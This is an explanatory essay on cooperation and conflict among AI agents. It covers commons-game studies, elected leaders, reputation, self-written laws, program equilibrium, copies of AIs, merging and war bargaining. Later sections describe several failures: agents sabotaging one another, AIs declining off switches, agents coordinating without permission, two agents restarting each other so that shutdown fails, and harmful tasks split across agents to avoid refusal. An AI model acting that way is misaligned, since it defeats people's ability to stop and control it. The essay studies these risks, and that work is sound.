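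An agent that requests slots more often than its rivals gets more of them, but if all of them send 30 requests a second, none has an advantage and the system has to process all the requests. This resembles the contests between Hobbes's rivals. Anthropic attributes the problem to the agents' similarity, as it does with the price-fixing. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that this would depend on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

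### Hundreds of agents that copy success

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people who use AI assistants copy whatever works for others, as they probably will. In its example, many assistants share an online service that slows down for everyone when too many of them use it heavily. The assistants do not know one another and act too fast for their users to approve each decision.

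The researchers asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. Half the requests were for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half were for one that served the player, using words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". Each model first described its strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, game and type of request, 9,216 in all.

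Each of the three games lasted 20 rounds. The first was the public goods game with doubled contributions, which has the same payoffs as the pot game when there are four players. In the second, the collective-risk game, each player could keep 1 or give it up, and everyone received 2 if at least half the group gave. In the third, players harvested a stock that regrew. Heavy harvesting took twice as much as light harvesting, and a single round in which everyone harvested heavily destroyed the stock.

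The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user played four games with a program drawn from the matching set, then compared earnings with another user picked at random. The user was more likely to copy the other's model and attitude the more the other had earned. A few users switched at random. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 repetitions. Welfare of 0% is the lowest total the group could have produced, and 100% is the highest.

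| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with a group-serving attitude, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with a group-serving attitude, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Small groups protect cooperation partly because a contributor gets back more of each unit it puts into the public good, 0.5 in a group of four compared with 0.03 in a group of 64.

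Small groups also make it likelier that cooperators meet only one another. Suppose some players contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone contributed in the round before, while the rest never contribute. In a group of four, a conditional player loses 0.5 in the first round but gains 1 in each of the other 19 rounds if the other three are also conditional. If a share p of the population is conditional, this pays when

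19p³ > 0.5, that is, when p is above about 0.30.

In a group of 64, the first-round loss is 0.97 and all 63 other players have to be conditional, so the requirement becomes 19p⁶³ > 0.97. Conditional players then do better only if they make up more than 95% of the population. Willis and colleagues give a similar explanation, which they call group selection. Some small groups happen to consist entirely of cooperators, and they earn enough for others to copy them.

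Real strategies were often more forgiving than this. In the public goods game, the group-serving programs from Claude and GPT most closely matched a rule of contributing whenever at least one of the three other players had contributed, while Gemini's most closely matched a rule requiring all three to have contributed.

Small groups helped cooperation less in the collective-risk game. Once half the group has contributed, further contributions are wasted, and the group-serving programs tended to contribute too much. Selfish programs could keep their unit without endangering the benefit, so they earned more and spread. Welfare still reached 57% because enough of the selfish programs contributed in groups of four.

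The experiment leaves out most of what Ostrom's villagers relied on. Each program saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so it could not identify free riders, and the programs could not communicate. They could react to events during a game, but their authors could not revise them while it was running. The models were small and set to low reasoning effort to save money. The low welfare in groups of 64 is therefore a better forecast for large, anonymous crowds without rules, like Hardin's open pasture, than for 64 agents that know one another and can make agreements.

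### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to the GovSim fishery. Four of the eight agents were candidates, with instructions that ranged from altruistic to competitive. In each of up to six cycles, the candidates proposed policies and the other four agents voted. The winner saw everyone's true catch, reported on it and opened the discussion, but could not force anyone to follow the policy.

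Over 640 simulations with three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish in total than groups without leaders and lasted 129% longer. The results for GPT-4o, with agents instructed to be truthful, show how much depended on the leader:

| Leader | Total catch | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Groups that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
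| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elections, so voting seems to help mainly by keeping out competitive candidates, who often received no votes. Part of the gain from elections may also be unrelated to leadership. The groups without leaders contained only neutral agents, while every group with elections included at least one candidate instructed to care about the group. Those candidates would have fished less even if nobody had elected them.

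### Reputation and binding promises

Törbel's villagers knew who had sent too many cows to the shared pasture. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 agents a way to keep track of one another. After each encounter, the agents rated their partners, could gossip about them, and decided whether to deal with them again. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and some had instructions to act selfishly.

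| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Honouring an investment deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| With ratings only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| With gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| With neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Only the energy-saving scheme resembles a commons, because each agent's choice affects everyone. In the other two games an agent can avoid a bad partner, which is harder when all the agents fish in one lake.

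The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show how widely news has to travel. Two cooperators get 3 each, a defector gets 5 from a cooperator, and two defectors get 1 each. Suppose each future partner has a chance q of knowing that an agent defects, and defects against it in turn. Cooperating forever is at least as good as defecting forever when

3 ≥ 5 − 4qδ, that is, when qδ ≥ 1/2.

If δ is 0.9, at least 56% of future partners have to know. Gossip could help reach that share, but about 90% of the agents' gossip in the energy-saving scheme was praise. That may be one reason the gossip added so little to the ratings.

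Agents can also promise not to withdraw from a shared resource without notice. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank with 15 depositors, each an AI agent. The bank could survive if they kept their money in, but each withdrawal could force it to sell assets at a loss, so a depositor who expected others to withdraw had reason to withdraw first. The bank failed in 77% of runs across seven models. When depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, it failed in 26%.

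Paying depositors to stay worked less well, partly because the bank bore the cost. The coalitions worked best when many depositors joined early, before a run had begun. But the simulation enforced the promises, so the agents never had to find a way to make members keep them.

### Laws the agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026), Rehm let GovSim agents write their own laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each proposal and previewed its effects, the five agents voted, and the simulation enforced whatever passed. Laws could cap catches, fine members, move savings between them or expel someone. Each agent needed 7 tons a month and dropped out for good if it ran short and had no savings.

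Rehm ran eight models under three conditions, with 40 runs for each. When the lake could supply 50 tons a month and the agents needed 35, the share of groups that lasted twelve months without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. The gain is no longer statistically clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake's monthly supply shrank to 32.5 tons, 5% of groups succeeded with or without laws. When it shrank to 28 tons, laws raised the share from zero to 2.5%.

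In the harshest condition, 28 tons of fish would feed four agents indefinitely but not five. Any four would gain by expelling the fifth, so the group of five is unstable in the sense used for the farmers. Yet the agents rarely expelled anyone. Across the three conditions, laws whose preview named an agent to expel made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of these laws passed. Many of the groups then ran out of fish.

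The agents' reluctance to remove an agent depended heavily on how the choice was presented. Rehm had agents vote on different versions of one law. When the preview named the agent who would be expelled, 8% voted for the law. When the expulsion would happen only in some later crisis and the preview named nobody, 55% did, even though most of those voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. In a separate test under the worst scarcity, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after reading one about self-interest.

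In the harshest condition, success rose from 2.5% to 27.5% when agents reasoned at length before acting, and by the same amount when they instead started with a shared reserve of 100 tons. The agents that reasoned at length proposed and passed more expulsions, while those with a reserve hardly ever proposed any. Ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five members by sharing it out. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised success to 15%, which could be due to chance. Rehm notes that other studies have found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Reasoning may have helped in this fishery because the agents had to foresee a shortage.

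Rules also affect outcomes when agents trade instead of sharing a stock. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the same four buyers and four sellers, with the same payoffs, under five sets of market rules. The agents achieved 89% of the possible gains when a central system matched sealed bids, and 56% when they bargained in random pairs.

### Paying when nothing is at stake

Agents can also cooperate when it doesn't benefit the group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents play a ten-round collective-risk game. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool each round. If the pool ends below 120, all the players lose their remaining units with probability p. If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each can expect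 to keep 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above 1/2.

In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk p was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying protected nothing. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice would earn more at each risk, but they still paid the same amount.

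A habit like this can look like successful cooperation while wasting much of the group's resources. Groups running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups running on Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game. But the Gemini groups lost 21% of the best possible payoff, mostly by contributing when the risk was too low to justify it, and the Grok groups lost 80% by contributing far more than the target required. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then stopped, so its groups almost always missed the target.

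Contributing exactly enough to reach the target also leaves a group no margin when it includes an agent running a different model. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six who all play together, the model that paid least did best, because everyone faces the same risk and whoever pays less keeps more. With p at 0.9, this selection would cut the share of games that reach the target to 47%, from 76% if the model were picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini, which paid exactly an equal share, did best at moderate and high risk. The groups stayed at six, so this result is consistent with the finding that large groups are worse for cooperation. In a larger population, cooperators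 can earn more in groups of their own kind than free riders earn elsewhere, just as one cage could outperform another in Muir's experiments.

### Whether the models recognise the games

Language models' training data probably includes many discussions of the tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that shares fairly in an experiment may be repeating a textbook answer, and could behave differently in a real dispute over computing time. The problem grows as tests age. GovSim has been public since 2024, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of its lake scenario.

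Huynh and colleagues tested part of this objection by rewording their game. The original instructions described the game as a collective-risk social dilemma and used the terms "climate account" and "disaster". A neutral version removed the name and the loaded words. A third version kept the neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered. The table shows the average payment per player, out of 40, when the risk was zero.

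| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral, with a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the game's name made little difference, so the name did not prompt the models to pay. They could still have recognised the game from its rules and numbers, which the neutral version kept. But a model copying the published results would have paid less at low risk, as people did. A general habit of paying an equal share fits most of the models better. For three of them, a single sentence about their goal sharply weakened that habit at zero risk.

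Recognising a dilemma also does not guarantee that a model handles it well. Hardin's argument was famous long before the first GovSim study in 2024, yet most of the models in that study overfished the lake until the stock collapsed.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a group of agents maintains a norm itself. Researchers would remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another. If the behaviour then disappears, the group was maintaining it. If it continues and the group never maintained it, the agents may have learned it in training. Researchers would also repeat the experiment many times, because groups that make their own norms should sometimes settle on different ones, as villages do.

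*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test, a 2024 contest whose entrants built agents without knowing which social scenarios or partners the agents would face. The agents had moderate success at negotiating but did poorly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The language model inside each agent might still have been trained on stories similar to the scenarios.

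## Predictions for AI agents that can be copied and inspected

Anyone with access to a computer program can copy it exactly and read its code before it runs. A herder in Törbel could not be copied, and his neighbours could not read his thoughts to check whether he meant to keep a promise. Writers on AI have based some bold predictions on these two differences. Some expect agents to form groups far more cohesive than any firm or family. Others expect agents to have new reasons to fight, or expect everything that does not help an agent compete to slowly disappear.

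### Copies that accept deletion

A whole brain emulation would be software that imitates one person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) predicted that emulations would form superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

The argument starts from the claim that a group could produce more if it could delete its members freely. People work best when they are fresh, so a group could save an emulation in that state, start a new copy for each short task, delete it when it finished, and give its hardware to the next copy. Shulman suggests that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the best, so its lead would grow.

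Competition would then favour copies that accept deletion. If emulations are cheap to copy, people will make more of them until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Suppose an hour of computer time costs 10, and an ordinary emulation earns 10 an hour. If copies that accept deletion earn 20, they can bid 15 for that hour, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run. A government could ban the practice, but its economy might fall behind those of countries that allowed it.

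Some people might well be willing to be deleted. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Very few volunteers would be needed, because one person could be copied to make millions of workers.

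The premise that copies would share aims is weaker. Clones have the highest possible relatedness under Hamilton's rule, but that rule describes what selection favours over generations, whereas a new copy has the feelings of the original. If a selfish woman copies herself, she and her copy will each want sole ownership of her house. Shulman replies that an emulation that cares equally about all its future copies has a reason to make them care equally about one another. Trivers's ewe would also do better if her lambs shared, but unlike the emulation, she cannot edit their preferences.

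Copies would also diverge as they had different experiences. A superorganism could prevent this by deleting each copy after a short time and starting again from the saved version, whose loyalty it had already tested in staged situations. Such a group could outlast its members indefinitely, since each replacement would be identical to the member it replaced. But it would lose whatever the deleted copies had learned unless it saved new versions, whose loyalties might be different.

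The economist Robin Hanson expects looser groups. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes clans made up of all the copies of one person, who trust one another more than they trust outsiders. A clan needs only this trust, and its members could still compete for jobs and money.

### Copies that act alike

Developers already run many copies of the same language model at once, and the copies often make the same choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build a game together, 18 out of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop, agents given no guidance on subject titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Yet copies of one model, despite their similar habits, sabotaged one another when they had incompatible orders for the same server.

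Copies of an agent can work together when they have the same instructions. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Some agents built tools for the group and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that searched separately, but it used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per unit of computation.

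Similarity can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on how the agents reason. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation again pays 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, and defecting against a cooperator 5, while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent believes that its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability q. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when

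3q ≥ 5 − 4q, that is, when q ≥ 5/7, or about 0.71.

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that the copy's choice does not depend on the agent's, so the agent gains by defecting whatever the copy does. Two identical agents that accept this argument both defect and get 1 each, whereas they would both cooperate and get 3 each if they accepted the calculation above.

In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies all defected at once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that copies will cooperate simply because they are copies. The result is weaker evidence against the possibility of superorganisms, because members of a superorganism would want the same outcome, whereas each player in the game had its own score.

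Acting alike also makes failures larger. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of choosing a disastrous plan. On average, three choose it. The chance that all 30 choose it, leaving none to repair the damage, is almost zero if they choose independently but 10% if they always choose alike.

### Programs that read one another

Agents that can read one another's code may be able to cooperate even if they meet only once and have no court to enforce their promises. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied, each player submits a program instead of choosing directly. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit this program:

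*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a game with only one round. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

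The same idea works in the pot game. Suppose four players each submit a program that contributes its unit if all four programs have the same text and otherwise keeps it. Each player gets 2. A player who submits a different program gets 1, because the other three programs keep their units. If three players switch together to a program that always contributes, the fourth program keeps its unit and the three get 1.5 each, less than the 2 they got before. No player or coalition gains by leaving, so the group of four is stable.

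Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem for programs, which shows that unequal outcomes can be equilibria even in a single round. For example, both players could submit a program that makes the first always cooperate and the second defect two thirds of the time. The first would get 1 on average and the second 4.33, and neither could gain by submitting a different program. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Being able to read each other's code makes a fair agreement possible, but the players still have to agree on which program to submit.

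Requiring an exact match is fragile, since one extra space in either program's text makes both programs defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. Without that small probability, two such programs could simulate each other forever. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.2 against Oesterheld's, while one that always cooperates gets 3. Two programs of this kind cooperate even if their code differs.

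Both proposals assume that the text an agent shows is the program that will run. Tennenholtz's players can rely on this because one computer reads and runs both programs. Two rival companies would need hardware they both trusted, because otherwise an agent could show a cooperative program and run another. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams made up of copies of agents from each side. The inspectors would be reset regularly to a saved state, so they could not take secrets back to their own side.

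Even honest disclosure may reveal little about a language model. Training sets billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody can reliably read its goals from them. Comparing the numbers is easy but not enough, because copies of one model can have different instructions. The three agents on Anthropic's server ran on the same model but had different instructions, so comparing those as well would have revealed a mismatch.

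### Merging instead of trading

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade involves the costs that Coase described, such as those of negotiating and enforcing contracts. A merger avoids some of these, but the new company has to stop its managers from pursuing their own ends. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AIs could avoid both problems. They would build a new AI that would maximise a weighted average of their objectives, check its design, and then give it everything they owned. Dai thought that any society of AIs might eventually merge into one.

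Suppose one AI wants only forests and another wants only lakes. Each controls 50 units of land and devotes 10 of them to defences against the other, leaving 40 for its aim. A merged AI would need no defences, so it could have 50 units of forest and 50 of lake.

An AI that merges two others and maximises a weighted average of their aims might serve only one of those aims. If a forest AI and a lake AI merge with 100 units of land, every unit counts equally, and a lake adds slightly more to the weighted average than a forest, the merged AI turns all the land into lakes. The forest AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It would accept a fair coin toss to decide which aim gets all the land, since it could then expect 50 units of forest on average. But an agent that maximises a weighted average never prefers a coin toss to the better of the two results. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality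 vs. voluntary mergers*, concludes that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one. The problem is less severe when each aim has diminishing returns, because the merged AI would then want some forests and some lakes.

Agents that cannot merge could instead rewrite their own objectives to match. Dai thought they might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. If so, the process could stop when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left.

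Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. If AIs can merge, they may not need laws to keep peace among themselves. That would undermine Hanson's hope that AIs would respect human property because they would need the same laws. An AI that lets people shut it down also could not easily merge with one that does not, so developers who build in an off switch might put their AI at a disadvantage.

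Both concerns depend on merging being easy. Dai expected it to be easier to check a new AI during construction than to check what an existing one is running. That would be true of a program with a written objective, but current models get their goals from training, and developers cannot inspect those goals directly. Two AIs could still train a successor together and test its behaviour, as business partners test a new manager, but they would face some of the same risk that it has aims of its own. An AI might also break the agreement more easily than a company could, by hiding a copy of itself before the merger.

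### Bargains that fail

Merging also requires the agents to agree on weights, and they may fight if they cannot. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's answers to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly equal power.

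Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40 to war.

There may be no division that both sides prefer to war if they disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56 from war, for a total of 112, but there is only 100 to divide. Here, no division can satisfy both sides once each puts its chances above 62.5%. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but a weak side has a reason to claim that it is strong. Proving its strength can also put a side at a disadvantage, because revealing a planned attack helps its rival prepare.

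Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between people and AIs. Scores on AI tests cannot be converted into chances of victory, and there are no past wars between the two to learn from. People may also see no need to bargain because they assume that AIs will always obey. AIs that could read one another's code might avoid some of these mistakes, though each would have to expose its plans and weaknesses.

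Rational agents can also fight when they agree about the odds, if one of them cannot trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose two sides have 100 to divide in each of two years. A war now would destroy 20 of each year's 100, and the winner would take the rest. The stronger side has a 90% chance of winning now, so it expects 144 of the 160 left after a war. If it waits, its chance will fall to 20%. Its rival could then expect 64 from a war next year, so the rival would concede no more than 36, whatever it promises now. Even with all of this year's 100, the stronger side would get at most 136 from peace, so it attacks.

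Both sides would have done better with a peace that gave the declining side 150 over two years. But that would require the rising side to hand over 50 next year, when it could no longer be made to. If the declining side's chance fell only to 60%, it could expect at least 48 next year by threatening war. Added to this year's 100, that makes at least 148, which is more than 144, so the two could make peace. This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in AI ability. Some bargains would themselves cause a sudden shift in power. For example, an AI that accepts an off switch gives up much of its power to resist later demands.

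The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even highly intelligent AIs that do what their developers want may fail to agree, partly because there are many reasonable ways to divide the gains from peace. If one AI insists on an equal split and another on 60% because it contributed more, their demands add up to 110%. Each may refuse to give way, because an agent known to accept unfair offers invites more of them. They could look for a neutral rule to choose between the two standards, but any such rule would favour one side, so they would face the same disagreement over which rule to use.

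People from different societies have different standards too. The same article cites experiments in which one person offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second person refuses. The average offer was usually between 42% and 48% among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies. People in one place could therefore refuse an offer that is normal in another.

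Copies of one model would probably share a standard of fairness, which would remove this cause of conflict between them, but AIs from different developers might have different standards. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that developers agree on compatible systems before they know which arrangement would favour them. Developers could also build one system together, although they would then have to agree on its goals.

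### Agents that choose their groups

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sets out conditions under which language-model agents can divide into groups that no single agent prefers to leave. In its model, a group's value depends on the highest score among its members in each of three skills. A penalty for coordination, which rises with the number of members, reduces this value. Members share what remains equally.

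The paper proves that a stable division exists, and that agents can find it quickly, if the following conditions hold:

- Any two groups that an agent might join are worth either the same to it or clearly different amounts.
- The agent can reliably tell which is worth more.
- Replacing a member with a more capable one never lowers a group's value.
- Any move that benefits the agent that makes it also raises the combined value of all the groups.

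The last condition does much of the work, because it rules out harmful free riding like that of the seventh worker in Axtell's team.

The agents in the experiments also failed to meet the theorem's condition that they distinguish differences in value of about 0.04 between groups. They ran on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all from 2024, and could not reliably compare groups whose values differed by less than about 0.14 to 0.22. A second theorem allows for inconsistent choices and predicts a stable division in at least 35% of cases. The measured rate was 73% when agents were given instructions that took them through the benefits and drawbacks of each group, and 42% when they were simply asked for a preference.

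Those rates show how consistently agents said they were content with their groups, which matters for whether a group holds together, but not whether the agents had chosen well. Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking each agent whether it preferred another group. By the paper's own formula and skill scores, every agent would get at least 0.51 by working alone, but no more than 0.20 in any pair and less in a larger group. So the only division that no agent could gain by leaving was the one in which all six worked alone.

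### What competition wears away

Competition may also change what agents value, even if they never fight. The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander argued in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that when competition is intense enough, those who give up some other value to compete better will displace those who do not, until everyone has given it up and nobody has gained an advantage.

Suppose all agents earn 20% a year on what they own. Half reinvest everything. The other half spend a tenth of their earnings on music, so their wealth grows by 18% a year. The music lovers start with half of all wealth, but have 16% after a hundred years and less than 1% after three hundred. They can still afford more music every year as long as total wealth keeps growing. The music lovers disappear if total wealth is fixed, or if the price of computing rises until only the most productive agents can pay it.

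Shulman sees a danger in competition between superorganisms. If a change to an emulation's mind raised its output but might also alter its values, a group that refused the change could fall behind and be unable to pay for its hardware. A single authority could forbid such changes, but Shulman counts the possibility that it would become a permanent dictatorship among the risks.

Yet competition has produced much of what people value. Animals and people evolved under intense competition, and many species still form friendships, play and care for their young. Groups whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone, and anger at cheats protects those groups from free riders. Competition can also sustain a variety of species, because when one becomes common, others gain by specialising in eating it, infecting it or using what it leaves behind.

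This reply depends on conditions that AIs may not meet. Agents have a reason to be fair when they are roughly equal in power, can gain from one another and remember who cheated. An AI far stronger than all its rivals combined would not need their goodwill. An AI that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it would have less reason to be honest as a general habit. If AIs could monitor one another perfectly, they might cooperate more than people do without developing anything like trust.

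Competition also does little to protect anyone with nothing to offer. Kindness towards trading partners can benefit an agent, but kindness towards people who can no longer work or fight may only put it at a disadvantage. Muir bred peaceful hens by selecting whole cages, and which human values survive among competing AIs would similarly depend on what the competition selects for.

In one of the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies handing more and more decisions to AI managers because those that do grow faster. The companies increasingly trade with one another instead of serving people, and nobody can slow them down. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live. Replacing any one company would change little, because another would take over its role.

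Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that the companies' owners would not want to die. AI managers that served the owners would warn them and help them agree on limits. On this view, the disaster happens because individual AIs fail to do what their owners want, and solving that problem would remove most of the danger.

Hardin's pasture shows where the two views differ. An AI that perfectly served one herder would advise adding a cow, since the other herders would bear most of the harm from overgrazing. It could also help that herder negotiate a limit with the others, who would have equally capable advisers. Christiano's objection is persuasive if AI makes such agreements easy to reach and enforce before the pasture is bare. If competition moves faster than negotiation, serving each herder well would not prevent overgrazing.

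### Whether a group has aims of its own

Critch's companies behave as if they wanted to grow, whatever their owners want. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what makes a collection of agents a single agent. As a working test, he asks whether it makes sense to model the collection as a single agent. A chess team that votes on its moves would pass if we could predict the moves better by assuming that the team wants to win than by studying each player.

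Dai's merged AI would have one objective, and the agents that merged to form it would no longer exist separately. Richard Ngo, who also works on the theory of AI, has proposed a different picture called coalitional agency, in which a larger agent is a coalition of smaller ones. The smaller agents keep their own aims and make decisions by a procedure that gives them no reason to lie.

Simply adding up the members' stated preferences gives them a reason to lie. Suppose Anna would gain 3 if a group chose plan X, and Ben would gain 5 if it chose plan Y. The group should choose Y, but if Anna claims that X is worth 10 to her, it chooses X and gains 3 instead of 5. One remedy is to make any member whose claim changes the decision pay what the others lose. Anna would then have to pay 5 for a plan worth 3 to her, so she would have no reason to exaggerate. An agent built this way could contain members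 who disagree and still act consistently.

Some writers in 2026 use "macroagent" more broadly, for any process that pursues a goal and has agents among its parts, such as a company, a country or a team of AIs. Each of these has a shared memory and rules for how its members interact. The memory and rules can remain after every member has changed, which helps explain how a group persists. They can also give the group an aim that few of its members share. For example, a tobacco company may spread misinformation to protect its profits even if most of its employees would never do so for their own benefit.

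Safe members therefore do not guarantee a safe group. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that a group can lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. Suppose each of two agents shuts down when told to, but also has the job of restarting the other if it stops. A person who shuts them down one at a time will never get both to stay off. Someone can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and give each to a different agent, so that no agent sees anything to refuse.

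Anthropic (2026) found that teams of individually safety-trained agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. City St George's, a London university, reports that groups of agents settled on options that did not match the agents' individual preferences. Their behaviour could change in kind as the group grew, so a test at one size was a poor guide to another. The study used a deliberately simple task and did not measure departures from human values.

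Anderson also argues that groups formed without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than the average agent. An agent can often achieve a modest goal alone, but an agent with an ambitious goal needs help and so has more reason to recruit. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals. If half of those start a group, but only 1% of the others do, there will be about 5 ambitious groups and 10 modest ones, so the 1% of agents with ambitious goals will lead a third of the groups. Attempts to break up such groups could increase that share, because persistent and secretive groups would be more likely to survive.

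The argument applies more to agents that start groups than to those that join them. A recruit has little reason to work for another agent's ambitious goal unless it gains something, so a group may have to settle for a modest aim that suits everyone. In 2026 there were incidents in which agents coordinated without permission. Anderson calls the evidence from them mixed, since one group formed largely when its members got stuck but kept to a modest goal. Recruiting may become easier if developers train agents to take orders from other agents, as some already do. Training agents to resist such influence has a drawback too, because an agent that holds firmly to its task may also be quicker to fight others that get in its way.
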